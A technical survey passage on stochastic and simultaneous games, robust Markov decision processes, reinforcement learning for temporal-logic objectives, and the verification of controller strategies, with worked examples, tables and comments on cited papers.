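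They call such a strategy hyperoptimal, and it can exist only if the opponent has no optimal strategy. The converse is false. Suppose a snowball thrown at a hiding controller explodes and reduces the controller's payoff from 1 to 0.5. The value is then 0.5 and the controller still has no optimal strategy, but the adversary has no hyperoptimal strategy. If the adversary throws with probability above 1/2 in every round, the controller can hide and get 0.5. Otherwise, the controller can run in a round where the adversary throws with probability at most 1/2, which gives it an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

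### Getting home again and again

Tasks that involve infinite repetition cause more serious trouble. In a game analysed by Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2022), in *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games*, a controller who gets home goes back behind the bush for another round, while a hit ends the game. The task is "always eventually home". (A Büchi objective is a task of the form "always eventually", and a co-Büchi objective has the form "eventually always".)

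Every memoryless strategy now guarantees 0. If the controller runs with a fixed positive probability, an adversary who always throws is certain to hit it eventually. If it never runs, the adversary never throws. Finitely many modes do not help against an adversary who can track them and throw exactly when the controller might run. The modes in which it might run have a smallest positive running probability, so each trip home carries at least that much risk of being hit, and the controller cannot survive infinitely many trips.

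With infinite memory, the controller can succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. After k trips home, it runs with probability ε/2^(k+1) in each round until it gets home again. The risk of a hit before the next trip is at most ε/2^(k+1), and these risks add up to at most ε. The running probability must fall with the number of trips and not with the number of rounds. If it halved every round, an adversary who always waited would see the controller run only finitely often. (Bordais and colleagues make it fall with the number of visits to the hiding place, which works only if a repeated round doesn't count as a new visit.)

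Parity rewards give the wrong value in this game, however small ε is. Home has colour 1 and the other states have colour 0. Let play stop with probability a at home and b behind the bush, and write w and v for the values of those two states. The same reasoning as before gives

w = a + (1 − a)v and v = (1 − b)w²/(2w − v).

The solution is

v = a(1 − √b)/(√b + a(1 − √b)),

and the controller runs with probability √b/(1 + √b). The parity scheme sets a = ε and b = ε², which makes v = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). This tends to 1/2, although the worst-case value of the task is 1. Other choices of b give other limits.

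| Stopping probability behind the bush (a = ε) | Value at ε = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.083 | 0 |
| ε² | 0.497 | 1/2 |
| ε³ | 0.909 | 1 |
| ε⁴ | 0.990 | 1 |

If the controller runs with probability p in each round, an adversary that throws hits it with probability p. An adversary that waits keeps it behind the bush for about 1/p rounds, so play stops there with probability about b/p before the next trip. The best compromise is p ≈ √b, which makes both probabilities about √b. This risk is negligible compared with the probability a of stopping at home only if √b is much smaller than a, whereas in turn-based games it was enough for b to be much smaller than a.

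If b tends to 0 before a does, v tends to the correct value of 1. The repeated limit used for turn-based games also gives the value of any simultaneous parity game. In their 2024 paper on state-dependent discounting, Asadi and colleagues show that a single set of discount factors can also approximate this value. The stopping probability for the most important colour must be extremely small, and each of the others must be at most the previous one raised to a power that depends on the game.

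Even then, the strategies do not carry over. With b = ε⁴, the best worst-case return at ε = 0.01 is 0.990, but the strategy that achieves it runs with a fixed positive probability, so its guaranteed probability of satisfying the actual task is 0. Every discounted optimum in this game is useless in this way, whereas in the single-trip game only the limiting strategy was.

For co-Büchi objectives, by contrast, Bordais and colleagues find that the controller always has memoryless near-optimal strategies, but an optimal strategy, when one exists, may need infinite memory. For Büchi objectives, if optimal strategies exist from every state, some memoryless strategy is optimal.

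### Calculating the values

Unlike turn-based parity games, simultaneous games can have irrational values even if all the input numbers are rational. At γ = 1/2, for example, the value of the snowball game is 2 − √2.

Near-optimal strategies may also need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits. In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee avoided this by writing each number as a few powers of two added or subtracted, with the exponents in binary. For example, 2^(−1) − 2^(−2ⁿ) has about 2ⁿ binary digits but only two terms in this form.

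They use these numbers in short certificates for approximate values. A certificate contains a strategy for each player, and lower and upper bounds on the discounted return that each strategy guarantees from each state. To check the bounds for one strategy, we fix it and apply the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations once. If no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises, the true values lie between them. The discount factors are close enough to 1 for these returns to approximate the values of the original game.

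Approximating the values is therefore in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The earlier method needed an oracle for NP problems to check a proposed solution. The new result covers reachability, long-run averages and parity conditions. If the value is known to be either at least α + ε or at most α − ε, the problem of deciding between the two cases is in both NP and coNP.

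Comparing a value exactly with a threshold appears to be harder. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive integer. That integer can have exponentially many digits because the program can square numbers repeatedly. The proof builds a game that carries out the program, mainly by using a state that multiplies. If the probability of winning minus the probability of losing is x in one state and y in another, it is xy/8 in the new state. The result holds even if each player has only two actions and the game has no random moves.

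### A controller that reveals its policy

*Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) uses simultaneous games to protect systems such as drones from an attacker who tampers with their control signals. The controller first commits to a randomised policy. The attacker can observe that policy for as long as it likes before choosing its own, but both act simultaneously at each step, so the attacker knows the probabilities of the controller's actions but not its current action.

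Their example is a robot that has to advance by one cell. The controller and the attacker each choose "move" or "stay". In the printed version, the robot stays where it is when both choose "stay", so an attacker who always chooses "stay" wins. The argument works if the robot advances whenever the choices match. A controller who tosses a fair coin then has a 1/2 chance of advancing at every step, whatever the attacker does, and eventually succeeds with probability 1. An attacker who saw the controller's action before choosing could always choose the opposite, and the robot would never move.

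The guarantee thus depends on keeping the current action secret, as it does in the snowball game. There, an adversary who saw each action first could throw only when the controller ran, reducing the value from 1 to 0.

Revealing the policy, by contrast, does not lower the controller's value if both players may use any strategy. As Asadi and colleagues recall, the value of a simultaneous parity game is the same whichever player commits first. But Niu and Clark consider only memoryless policies, for which the order can matter a lot. In the game of repeated trips home, a memoryless controller who commits first can guarantee only 0. If a memoryless adversary had to commit first, the controller could always succeed by hiding from an adversary who sometimes throws and running from one who never does.

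Niu and Clark also assume that an optimal policy exists. They cite von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers a single simultaneous choice but not a game that may go on for ever. In their main lemma, they state that the satisfaction probabilities are the only solution of the undiscounted Bellman equations, and their method then takes a policy that is optimal for each state's equation. But setting every value to 0, or every value to 1, also solves the equations as written. In the original snowball game, if the values of the two final states are fixed, the equation v = 1/(2 − v) has only one solution, v = 1. However, the policy it gives is to hide for ever, which guarantees a satisfaction probability of only 0.

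Their algorithm avoids this policy only because it stops early. It starts from 0, produces the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and stops when two successive values are close. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it stops at about 0.990, an error a hundred times the tolerance. The policy at that point runs with probability about 0.0099 and therefore guarantees about 0.990. Grobelna and colleagues point out that this stopping rule does not bound the error in general. They give the first correct rule for simultaneous games, which also calculates upper bounds on the values and stops when the lower and upper bounds are close. Two earlier attempts contained mistakes.

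Recurring tasks raise another problem, whatever the order of moves. Niu and Clark treat a set of states as safely accepting if the controller can keep play inside it, it contains the right states for the task, and play can get from any state in it to any other. But getting from one state to another may require the adversary's cooperation. In the game of repeated trips, a controller who always hides stays within the set containing the bush and home, and gets home whenever the adversary throws. The method would therefore compute a satisfaction probability of 1 and accept a policy that fails against an adversary who always waits.

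This problem may not have affected Niu and Clark's simulated drone, whose control signal can be stronger than the attacker's (up to 0.3 in each direction, against 0.2). The drone had to make three deliveries in order, return home and stay there, while avoiding obstacles on a map of 400 cells. Over eight starting points, a policy that accounted for the attacker succeeded with an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.37 for one that ignored the attacker. On a patrol task, the average penalty for hitting obstacles was 23.90 per round when the policy accounted for the attacker and 40.52 when it did not. That is a reduction of 41%, although the paper gives 28.67%. Both comparisons show the benefit of preparing for an attack. They do not show how much of that benefit comes from randomising, because Niu and Clark did not test a deterministic policy that accounted for the attacker.

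## An adversary who chooses the transition probabilities, and states that cannot be seen

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities of a real system exactly. A robust Markov decision process allows for this by giving each state and action a set of possible distributions over next states, instead of just one. The controller chooses the actions, and an adversary chooses the distributions from these sets. The adversary here represents what the designer does not know.

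### From a set of models to a game

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual translation into a turn-based game. The game has an extra state ⟨s, a⟩ for each state s and action a. When the controller picks a in s, play moves to ⟨s, a⟩. There the adversary picks a distribution from the set for that pair, and chance draws the next state from it. The translation requires the sets to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice at one pair does not restrict its choice at any other.

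For example, a dispenser gives a robot a bolt with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and a nut otherwise. The robot needs bolts on its first two tries. It can also use another machine, which completes the task with probability exactly 0.6.

| Robot's choice | Middle model (0.8) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Other machine | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A designer who plans with the middle model will choose the dispenser, which guarantees only 0.49.

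The adversary can pick any probability between 0.7 and 0.9, but the game only has to include the two endpoints as moves. Choosing between 0.7 and 0.9 with a fair coin, for instance, has the same effect as picking 0.8. The result is an ordinary finite game, so parity rewards work for it as before. But to learn from trial and error, the controller needs a simulator in which the adversary can set the probabilities.

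With more than two next states, the adversary first gives each its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the rest to the states that are worst for the controller, starting with the worst. Suppose three next states have values 0, 0.5 and 1, and their intervals are 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.6. The lower limits sum to 0.6, which leaves 0.4. The adversary adds 0.2 to the worst state, raising it to its upper limit of 0.3, and 0.2 to the middle state, raising it to 0.4. The expected value is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5.

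Lowering an interval's lower limit to 0 can reduce the worst-case satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. If a robot keeps trying a door that opens with probability between 0.01 and 0.2, it gets through with probability 1 in every model. If the lower limit is 0, the adversary can keep the door shut forever, so the worst-case probability is 0, although the model that uses the interval's midpoint still gives 1. Suilen and colleagues note that many methods avoid such jumps by assuming that all distributions in a set allow the same transitions.

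### Choosing once or at every visit

The adversary may choose its distribution for each state and action once, or it may choose again at every visit. A single choice suits a system whose probabilities are constant but only estimated, while repeated choices suit one whose probabilities change with weather or wear. An adversary that can choose again is at least as damaging, since it can always make the same choice at every visit.

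For discounted returns and rectangular sets, the two adversaries give the same worst-case value. Iyengar showed this in 2005, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) restates it, and Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) give a proof. As before, the adversary has a memoryless best reply to any memoryless controller, which here is a fixed choice of transition probabilities. The controller cannot raise its guarantee by learning that choice, because some fixed choice holds the return to at most the worst-case value even against a controller that knows the choice. Learning can still help when the true model is not the worst one.

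The same reasoning applies to a parity condition on the states, since both players again have pure memoryless optimal strategies. But for a temporal-logic task, these are the states of the product game, where the dispenser can appear more than once. Suppose the robot now needs a bolt first and a nut second.

| Task | Middle model | Adversary chooses once | Adversary chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
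| Two bolts | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A bolt, then a nut | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If the probability of a bolt is always p, the robot succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. An adversary who can choose p again for the second part can lower the success probability further by using 0.7 for the first part and 0.9 for the second. The product game always allows this, because the automaton records the first part, which makes the second visit to the dispenser a different state.

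The product game therefore gives only a lower bound if the real probability is unknown but fixed. If another machine could do the job with probability 0.08, a controller that solves the product game would choose it, although the dispenser would then guarantee 0.09. Suilen and colleagues suspected that temporal-logic tasks might be sensitive to such assumptions.

The difference can be much larger when the sets are not rectangular. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and play then returns to the start. The adversary decides which action is the good one before it sees the controller's choice. If it must decide once, the controller tries an action and knows from then on which one is good. If it can decide again each time, the controller can do no better than toss a coin. With a reward of 1 at each visit to the good state and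 a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 4.29 when the adversary decides once and 2.37 when it decides each time. For the task "from some moment on, always choose the good action", the worst-case probabilities are 1 and 0 respectively.

Another of his examples has two states, and the controller has no choices and earns 1 whenever play stays in the same state. The adversary chooses the probability that play moves to the first state next, which must be the same from both states. It can reduce the return to 0 by changing this probability at every step so that play alternates between the states, but if it keeps the probability fixed, it cannot reduce the return below about 4.99 at the same discount factor.

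Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that Bellman-style equations work in general only if the adversary's choices are independent between states. Its choices for different actions within a state may be linked, and then it matters, as in the games with simultaneous moves, whether the adversary sees the controller's action before choosing. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, the controller can expect a return of 55 if the adversary sees the action and 75 if it does not.

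### Exact values without listing every corner

In a set of distributions defined by linear inequalities, the corners correspond to the endpoints 0.7 and 0.9. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) assume rectangular sets of this kind and an adversary who sees each action in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*. They convert the model into a finite game in which the adversary picks corners. They use this game to prove that both players have pure memoryless optimal strategies for parity conditions.

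The finite game can be enormous. If 20 next states are equally likely and each probability may shift up or down by the same small amount, a corner raises ten of them and lowers the other ten. That gives 184,756 corners for a single action. (Asadi and colleagues also mention sets that limit the total shift as an example of this growth, but such a set has only 20 × 19 = 380 corners if no probability can reach 0.)

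Their algorithm works with the inequalities instead. For a given pure memoryless controller, it computes the exact worst-case probability in two stages.

1. It looks for sets of states in which the adversary can keep play for ever and get from any state to any other. If the largest colour in such a set is even, the adversary can make the controller fail there with certainty. If it is odd, the algorithm removes the states of that colour and searches the rest.
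2. It uses linear programming to find the adversary's best chance of reaching one of the failing sets. The unknowns are the expected number x of visits to each state and the expected number f of moves along each transition. For the dispenser, the condition that f/x lies between 0.7 and 0.9 is not linear, but the equivalent condition 0.7x ≤ f ≤ 0.9x is.

In the two-bolt task, the robot visits the dispenser once at the start and continues to the second try with probability at least 0.7. It therefore reaches success with probability at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

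Both stages take polynomial time. To improve the controller's strategy, the algorithm switches to any action with a better worst-case value one step ahead, but this can miss improvements. Suppose the controller stays forever in a state of colour 0, although it would succeed with probability 1 if it kept travelling to a state of colour 1 and back. Both states have value 0 under the current strategy, so looking one step ahead finds nothing better. When no one-step improvement exists, the algorithm therefore looks among states of equal value for places where the controller can succeed with probability 1 unless the adversary makes a choice that raises the controller's value.

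With n states and m actions, the algorithm stops after at most mⁿ rounds and needs only polynomial space. Deciding whether the worst-case probability reaches a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, as for ordinary stochastic parity games. It is at least as hard as for those games, because a robust model can represent an adversary's state by allowing every distribution over its successors.

Asadi and colleagues compared the algorithm with one that lists the corners and solves the finite game. They used a laptop processor, a 120-second limit and ten random seeds per setting. The two methods returned the same values in every comparison, but their speeds depended heavily on the number of next states per action.

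| Test problem | Next states per action | Method that lists corners | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | about √N for N states | timed out at a few hundred states | about 10 to 100 times faster at the largest sizes both could solve |
| Warehouse stock | about √N for N stock levels | timed out at a few hundred states | also 10 to 100 times faster, and solved up to about 1,200 states |
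| Walking on a frozen lake | at most 3 | solved more than 10,000 states | about 10 times slower |

With 1,200 stock levels there are 36 possible demands, and a set that limits each probability's shift separately can have about 9 billion corners. On the frozen lake each set has only a few corners, so listing them is quick and solving the linear programs takes most of the time. Both methods needed far fewer rounds than the worst-case bound.

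### A light that is sometimes wrong

All of these algorithms require a controller that can see the current state. A controller with limited sensors may not know which state of the product game it is in, because the game state is hidden or the automaton reads labels that the controller cannot see. It then cannot follow a memoryless strategy on the product game and has to base its actions on the history of its observations.

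Suppose a fair coin decides at the start which of two doors is safe. Each time the robot looks at a light, the light points to the safe door with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to the other door. The robot can look as often as it likes but can go through only one door. If it could see which door was safe, it would succeed with certainty and need no memory. If it relies only on the light's current signal, it can guarantee a success probability of at most 0.7.

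The robot can do better by looking until the light has pointed to one door k more times than to the other, and then choosing that door. It needs 2k − 1 modes to keep track of the difference. If the light is right with probability p at every look, the robot succeeds with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), and the adversary minimises this probability by keeping p at 0.7.

| Required lead k | Modes | Worst case | Middle model (0.8) |
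|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.927 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.986 | 0.999 |

The worst-case value is 1, but no strategy attains it, because the robot must choose a door after finitely many looks and may still be wrong. Under parity rewards, as in the snowball game, the best strategy therefore keeps changing as ε falls. Each look carries a small penalty, and the smaller the penalty, the more looks are worth taking. If the interval extended down to 0.5, the adversary could make the light useless and the value would drop to 1/2.

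Suilen and colleagues report that when states are hidden, fixed and changing transition probabilities can give different values even for rectangular sets. An adversary may want to respond to the controller's beliefs, which depend on past observations as well as the current state.

### Robust models and partially observed games

In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove that robust models with hidden states are equivalent to stochastic games in which each player sees only its own observations. They assume that the sets of possible transition probabilities are rectangular and given as lists of corners, and that the adversary can choose again at every step.

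A robust model again becomes a game once the states ⟨s, a⟩ are added and the adversary picks corners there. Each player observes the same thing in ⟨s, a⟩ as in s, so neither player learns anything from the extra move.

The reverse direction is harder because the adversary in a game receives an observation between the controller's move and its own, whereas in a robust model it picks a distribution straight after the controller's action. Latha and colleagues therefore put a dummy state before each of the adversary's states. There, each player receives a copy of the observation it would have had in the adversary's state, and the controller has only one useful action. The set of distributions for that action consists of every distribution the adversary could have produced by choosing or mixing its actions, so the adversary's state is no longer needed.

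An adversary who cannot see the state raises a further problem, because the distributions it may choose depend on that state. The robust model lets the adversary submit a table with one choice for each state the game might be in, but ordinary partially observed games allow only one choice for each observation. Latha and colleagues reconcile the two models by asking the adversary for the table's entries one at a time and using only the entry for the actual state.

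Because of the equivalence, results from a 2013 survey of partially observed games by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger carry over. The table shows the results for a controller that cannot see the full state. "Exponential" means that the problem can be solved in exponential time and is among the hardest such problems. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case.

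| Task | Can every play succeed? | Can the probability be 1? | Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Is the worst-case value at least q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid a state | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Eventually reach a state | exponential | exponential or open | undecidable | undecidable |
| Always eventually | exponential | exponential or open | undecidable | undecidable |
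| Eventually always | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any parity condition | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The two entries marked "exponential or open" are exponential if the adversary sees the full state and open if its view is also limited. All the questions in the table are decidable when both players see the full state.

The difficulty comes mainly from the hidden states, not the adversary. Suilen and colleagues recall that finding an optimal strategy over an infinite horizon is undecidable when states are hidden, even if the controller plays alone. The controller's estimate of the current state is a list of probabilities, and this list can take infinitely many values as observations accumulate.

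### Restrictions that restore an algorithm

If every play must succeed, the exact probabilities no longer matter. The controller needs to track only which states are possible. Since n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, the resulting game is finite but exponentially large.

Another restriction is to hide only a fact that never changes, such as which of finitely many known models is the true one. For parity conditions, Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether the controller can succeed with probability 1 takes polynomial time when there are two models. When there can be any finite number of models, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial space and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. The two-door problem has this form if the light's accuracy is known, with one model for each door that could be the safe one.

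A designer can also limit the controller's memory to a fixed number of modes, which leaves only finitely many pure strategies to try. If the adversary sees everything, we can treat each pair of state and mode as a single state and compute each strategy's exact guarantee with the linear programs of Asadi and colleagues. The best of these guarantees is a lower bound on the worst-case value. The search cannot rule out that more memory would help, and in the two-door problem more memory always helps.

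## What can be guaranteed from finite data, and what from a known model

A designer who has trained a controller wants to know how good that particular controller is, but most of the guarantees so far don't cover this. Three claims are easy to confuse.

- The optimal strategy of the enlarged game has the best worst-case satisfaction probability. For parity rewards this is a theorem, provided that ε is small enough.
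- The learner converges to that optimal strategy. For minimax-Q this is also a theorem, but it concerns infinitely many updates.
- The strategy that the learner has produced after a given number of steps is close to optimal. Neither theorem implies this.

### A failure that stays unseen

Suppose a controller must stay safe forever and can either wait or leave in its starting state. Each time it waits, it fails with probability p and otherwise remains in that state. If it leaves, it is safe forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails at once. Waiting forever is certain to succeed if p is 0, but if p is positive, however small, it eventually fails with probability 1, so leaving is better.

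Suppose the learner tries waiting N times. If p = 1/N, it sees no failure with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 0.37 for large N. If p = 1/(100N), that probability is about 0.99. When the learner sees no failure, it has the same data as it would if p were 0.

No way of using the data avoids this problem. Suppose that, as long as nothing fails, a strategy waits for ever with probability q and leaves at some point with probability 1 − q. It falls short of the best strategy by (1 − q)/2 if p is 0 and by at least q/2 if p is positive. One of these losses is at least 0.25, so no strategy is within 0.2 of the best in both cases. A learner that has seen N safe trials must in effect choose one case, and for at least one of p = 0 and p = 1/(100N), its chance of choosing wrongly is at least 0.497.

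Parity rewards have a related problem in this game, even if the learner converges perfectly. The return is ε/(ε + p − εp) for waiting and (1 + ε)/2 for leaving, so waiting has the higher return whenever ε is above p/(1 − p). At ε = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, waiting has a return of 0.99 but a satisfaction probability of 0. Leaving has the higher return only if ε is below about p, and p is unknown to the learner.

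### Two impossibility theorems

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that almost every LTL formula has this difficulty, even without an adversary. They use the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner samples N transitions of an unknown Markov decision process and then outputs a strategy. For every tolerance η > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the strategy's satisfaction probability must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within η of the best possible. A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm achieves this in every Markov decision process, with N at most polynomial in 1/η, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. N must not depend on the transition probabilities.

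They prove that a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels of any play determine whether the play satisfies the formula. "Safe now and at the next step" is finitary, but "always safe", "eventually at the goal" and any task that must go on for ever are not.

The proof uses two models with a starting state g. In one model, action a leaves g for the goal with probability p at each step, and action b leaves it for a trap with the same probability. The other model swaps the two actions. Until the learner has seen play leave g, it can only guess which action is right. N samples all stay in g with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the models, so (1 − p)ᴺ/2 must be at most δ. This gives

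N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1 and 1,609 if p = 0.001. No finite number of samples is enough for every p.

To cover the other formulas, Yang and colleagues use repeating plays whose outcome can still be reversed at any time. For example, a play that repeats "safe" for ever satisfies "always safe", but a single unsafe step at any point would violate it. Every formula that is not finitary has such a play, and with suitable labels the formula is equivalent to "eventually at the goal" in the two models. The algorithms in their experiments included an early one-player version of the reward scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues. The number of samples this version needed to be within 0.1 of the best in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

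Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use a different definition. Their learner runs for ever and outputs a new strategy at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these strategies may be more than η below the best. N can be any function of 1/η, 1/δ and the sizes of the model and the formula, even one that grows faster than any polynomial. They prove that no algorithm meets this definition for all "always safe" tasks.

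Their proof also uses two models, each with one action that never fails and one that fails with a tiny probability at each step. If η is below 1/2, no strategy is within η of the best in both models. The learner may get at most N of its first 2N + 1 strategies wrong, so more than half must be right. But if the failure probability is small enough, the learner probably sees no failure in that time and behaves the same way in both models. More than half of the strategies would then have to be right for one model and more than half for the other, which is impossible. With δ = 0.1, each of these incompatible events would need a probability of at least 0.8.

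Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if the best strategy for a slightly wrong model is still nearly the best for the true one. Discounted returns are robust, but safety objectives need not be. In one example from Alur and colleagues, an arbitrarily small error in the model's probabilities leads to a strategy that succeeds with probability 0, even though another succeeds with certainty.

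### Convergence without a finish line

Convergence in the limit is a weaker requirement, under which the satisfaction probabilities of the learner's strategies need only tend to the best possible value with probability 1. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm achieves this for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Le and colleagues found such an algorithm in 2024 for a controller without an opponent, which solves a sequence of problems whose discount factors approach 1.

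Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result for a single controller that has to reach a target. Stage k of their algorithm uses 2⁻ᵏ as its guess for the smallest positive transition probability, as its tolerance, and as the allowed probability of missing that tolerance. Once the guess is low enough, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best pure memoryless strategies and the rest, any returned strategy within the tolerance is optimal. The allowed probabilities of missing the tolerance have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages miss it, and from some stage on every strategy the algorithm returns is optimal.

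If the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.5, both conditions hold from stage 10. But the learner isn't given either number, so it cannot determine when it has reached that stage.

### What extra knowledge buys

A known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities makes a guarantee from finite data possible. If p in the waiting game is either 0 or at least 0.01, then 299 safe trials rule out p ≥ 0.01 with 95% confidence.

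A learner that knows the transition graph, meaning which transitions are possible, can solve the waiting game without any trials, because the answer depends only on whether p is 0. In other games the graph is not enough. Suppose an action leaves a state with a tiny probability p, and then leads to the goal with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. To find out which, the learner has to see several exits from the state, and each exit takes about 1/p trials. Some results therefore assume a limit on how slowly the process evolves. As Yang and colleagues explain, the sample size in a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu depends on how long the process takes to reach a steady state. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) relies on a similar quantity, the mixing time.

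A designer can also change the task. If the controller only has to stay safe for the first H steps, waiting succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᴴ, which is at least 1 − Hp. Overlooking a failure probability of 1/N then overstates the chance of success by at most H/N, or 0.001 for H = 100 and N = 100,000. Discounting has much the same effect. At ε = 0.01, the return for waiting is 1 if p = 0 and 0.999 if p = 0.00001. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition under which objectives can be learned from finite data. But a guarantee from finite data for the discounted task implies little about the original task, in which waiting is still certain to fail if p = 0.00001.

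A robust controller is more cautious. After N safe trials, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0 to about 3/N. Waiting has a worst-case value of 0 over this interval, so the robust controller leaves, which guarantees a value of 0.5. More data never changes this decision, even if p is 0.

### Learning in games

An adversary makes learning harder because it can hide parts of the game. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) describes a game in which the adversary moves first and can let the controller win immediately. It would never do this when playing to win, but if it does so throughout training, the controller never sees the rest of the game. Guarantees for games therefore assume that both players explore during training and become opponents only afterwards.

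*Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) gives an early guarantee of this kind. The controller has an LTL task and, separately, discounted rewards. The task must be realisable and have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a play if certain states recur. This covers visiting a region infinitely often, but not eventually staying in it forever. Under these assumptions, for any chosen tolerance, some memoryless strategy satisfies the task with probability 1 and has a worst-case return within that tolerance of the best. Wen and Topcu's algorithm learns such a strategy efficiently, without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities in advance.

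Realisability alone cannot make this possible. In both of Yang and colleagues' models, the controller can reach the goal with certainty, yet no learner can tell the models apart in a number of steps independent of p. Any such guarantee must also use some information about the transitions, such as the graph or a time limit. A guarantee that assumes realisability also does not cover games like the charging robot's, where the best worst-case probability is 0.1.

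Asadi and colleagues treat games in which the best probability of reaching a target may be below 1. They assume that the players know the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target in plays that reach it. If successful plays take 50 steps on average, at most 1% of them take more than 5,000, so stopping there lowers the probability of reaching the target only slightly. (The exact definition needs care in games, because several natural versions give no useful limit.) The players then work backwards from the last step, sampling each action to find a nearly optimal one. The number of samples is polynomial in the expected conditional distance, the numbers of states and actions, 1/η and 1/δ. Each player sees the current state only when it has the move, and the players need not share data or use the same algorithm.

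Random stopping would turn a parity task into a reachability task of this kind, but the conversion is correct only if ε is below a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities.

For simultaneous moves and a fixed horizon of H steps, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, about

R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (η² p_reach)

sampled plays are enough. Here R is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and p_reach reflects how easily play reaches the parts of the game that still need samples. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 16. Random stopping with three colours and ε = 0.01 can produce plays of a million steps on average, and for a horizon of that length H⁴ is 10²⁴.

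### Checking a strategy in a known model

Designers who know the transition probabilities can check a trained controller exactly. Once they fix its strategy, only the adversary has choices left, and the two-stage calculation for robust models works here too. A program finds the failing sets and then the adversary's best chance y(s) of reaching one from each state s. These chances are the smallest non-negative numbers that equal 1 in the failing sets and satisfy

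y(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) y(s′)

for every action a still available in s. The strategy's worst-case satisfaction probability is 1 − y(s₀).

For a controller that always waits in the game above, the inequality is y ≥ (1 − p)y + p. This forces y to be 1 if p is positive but allows y = 0 if p is 0. A tiny error in the model can therefore be as serious for the check as for the learner.

The check works however the strategy was produced, even if ε was too large or the learner had not converged. The robot-grid evaluation used it this way. Software can still be wrong. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Mungojerrie's model checker and learning algorithm disagreed.

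### Value iteration for parity games

The check does not show whether a better strategy exists. To find out, the designer needs the worst-case value of the whole game. Until 2026, the available algorithms used strategy iteration. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) proposes the first method that instead updates lower and upper bounds on the value of every state.

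The lower bounds start at 0 and the upper bounds at 1. Each round begins by applying the undiscounted Bellman equations to both, but this alone may not make them converge. Suppose the controller owns a state of colour 0, where it can stay or enter a lottery with a 0.5 chance of success. Staying for ever fails, so the value is 0.5. But the upper bound stays at 1, because each update takes the larger of 0.5 and the state's current bound.

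The rest of each round deals with such loops.

1. The algorithm keeps only the controller's actions that look best under the upper bounds and the adversary's actions that look best under the lower bounds.
2. In this smaller game, it finds the states from which one player can win with probability 1, and within them the sets of states that play need never leave.
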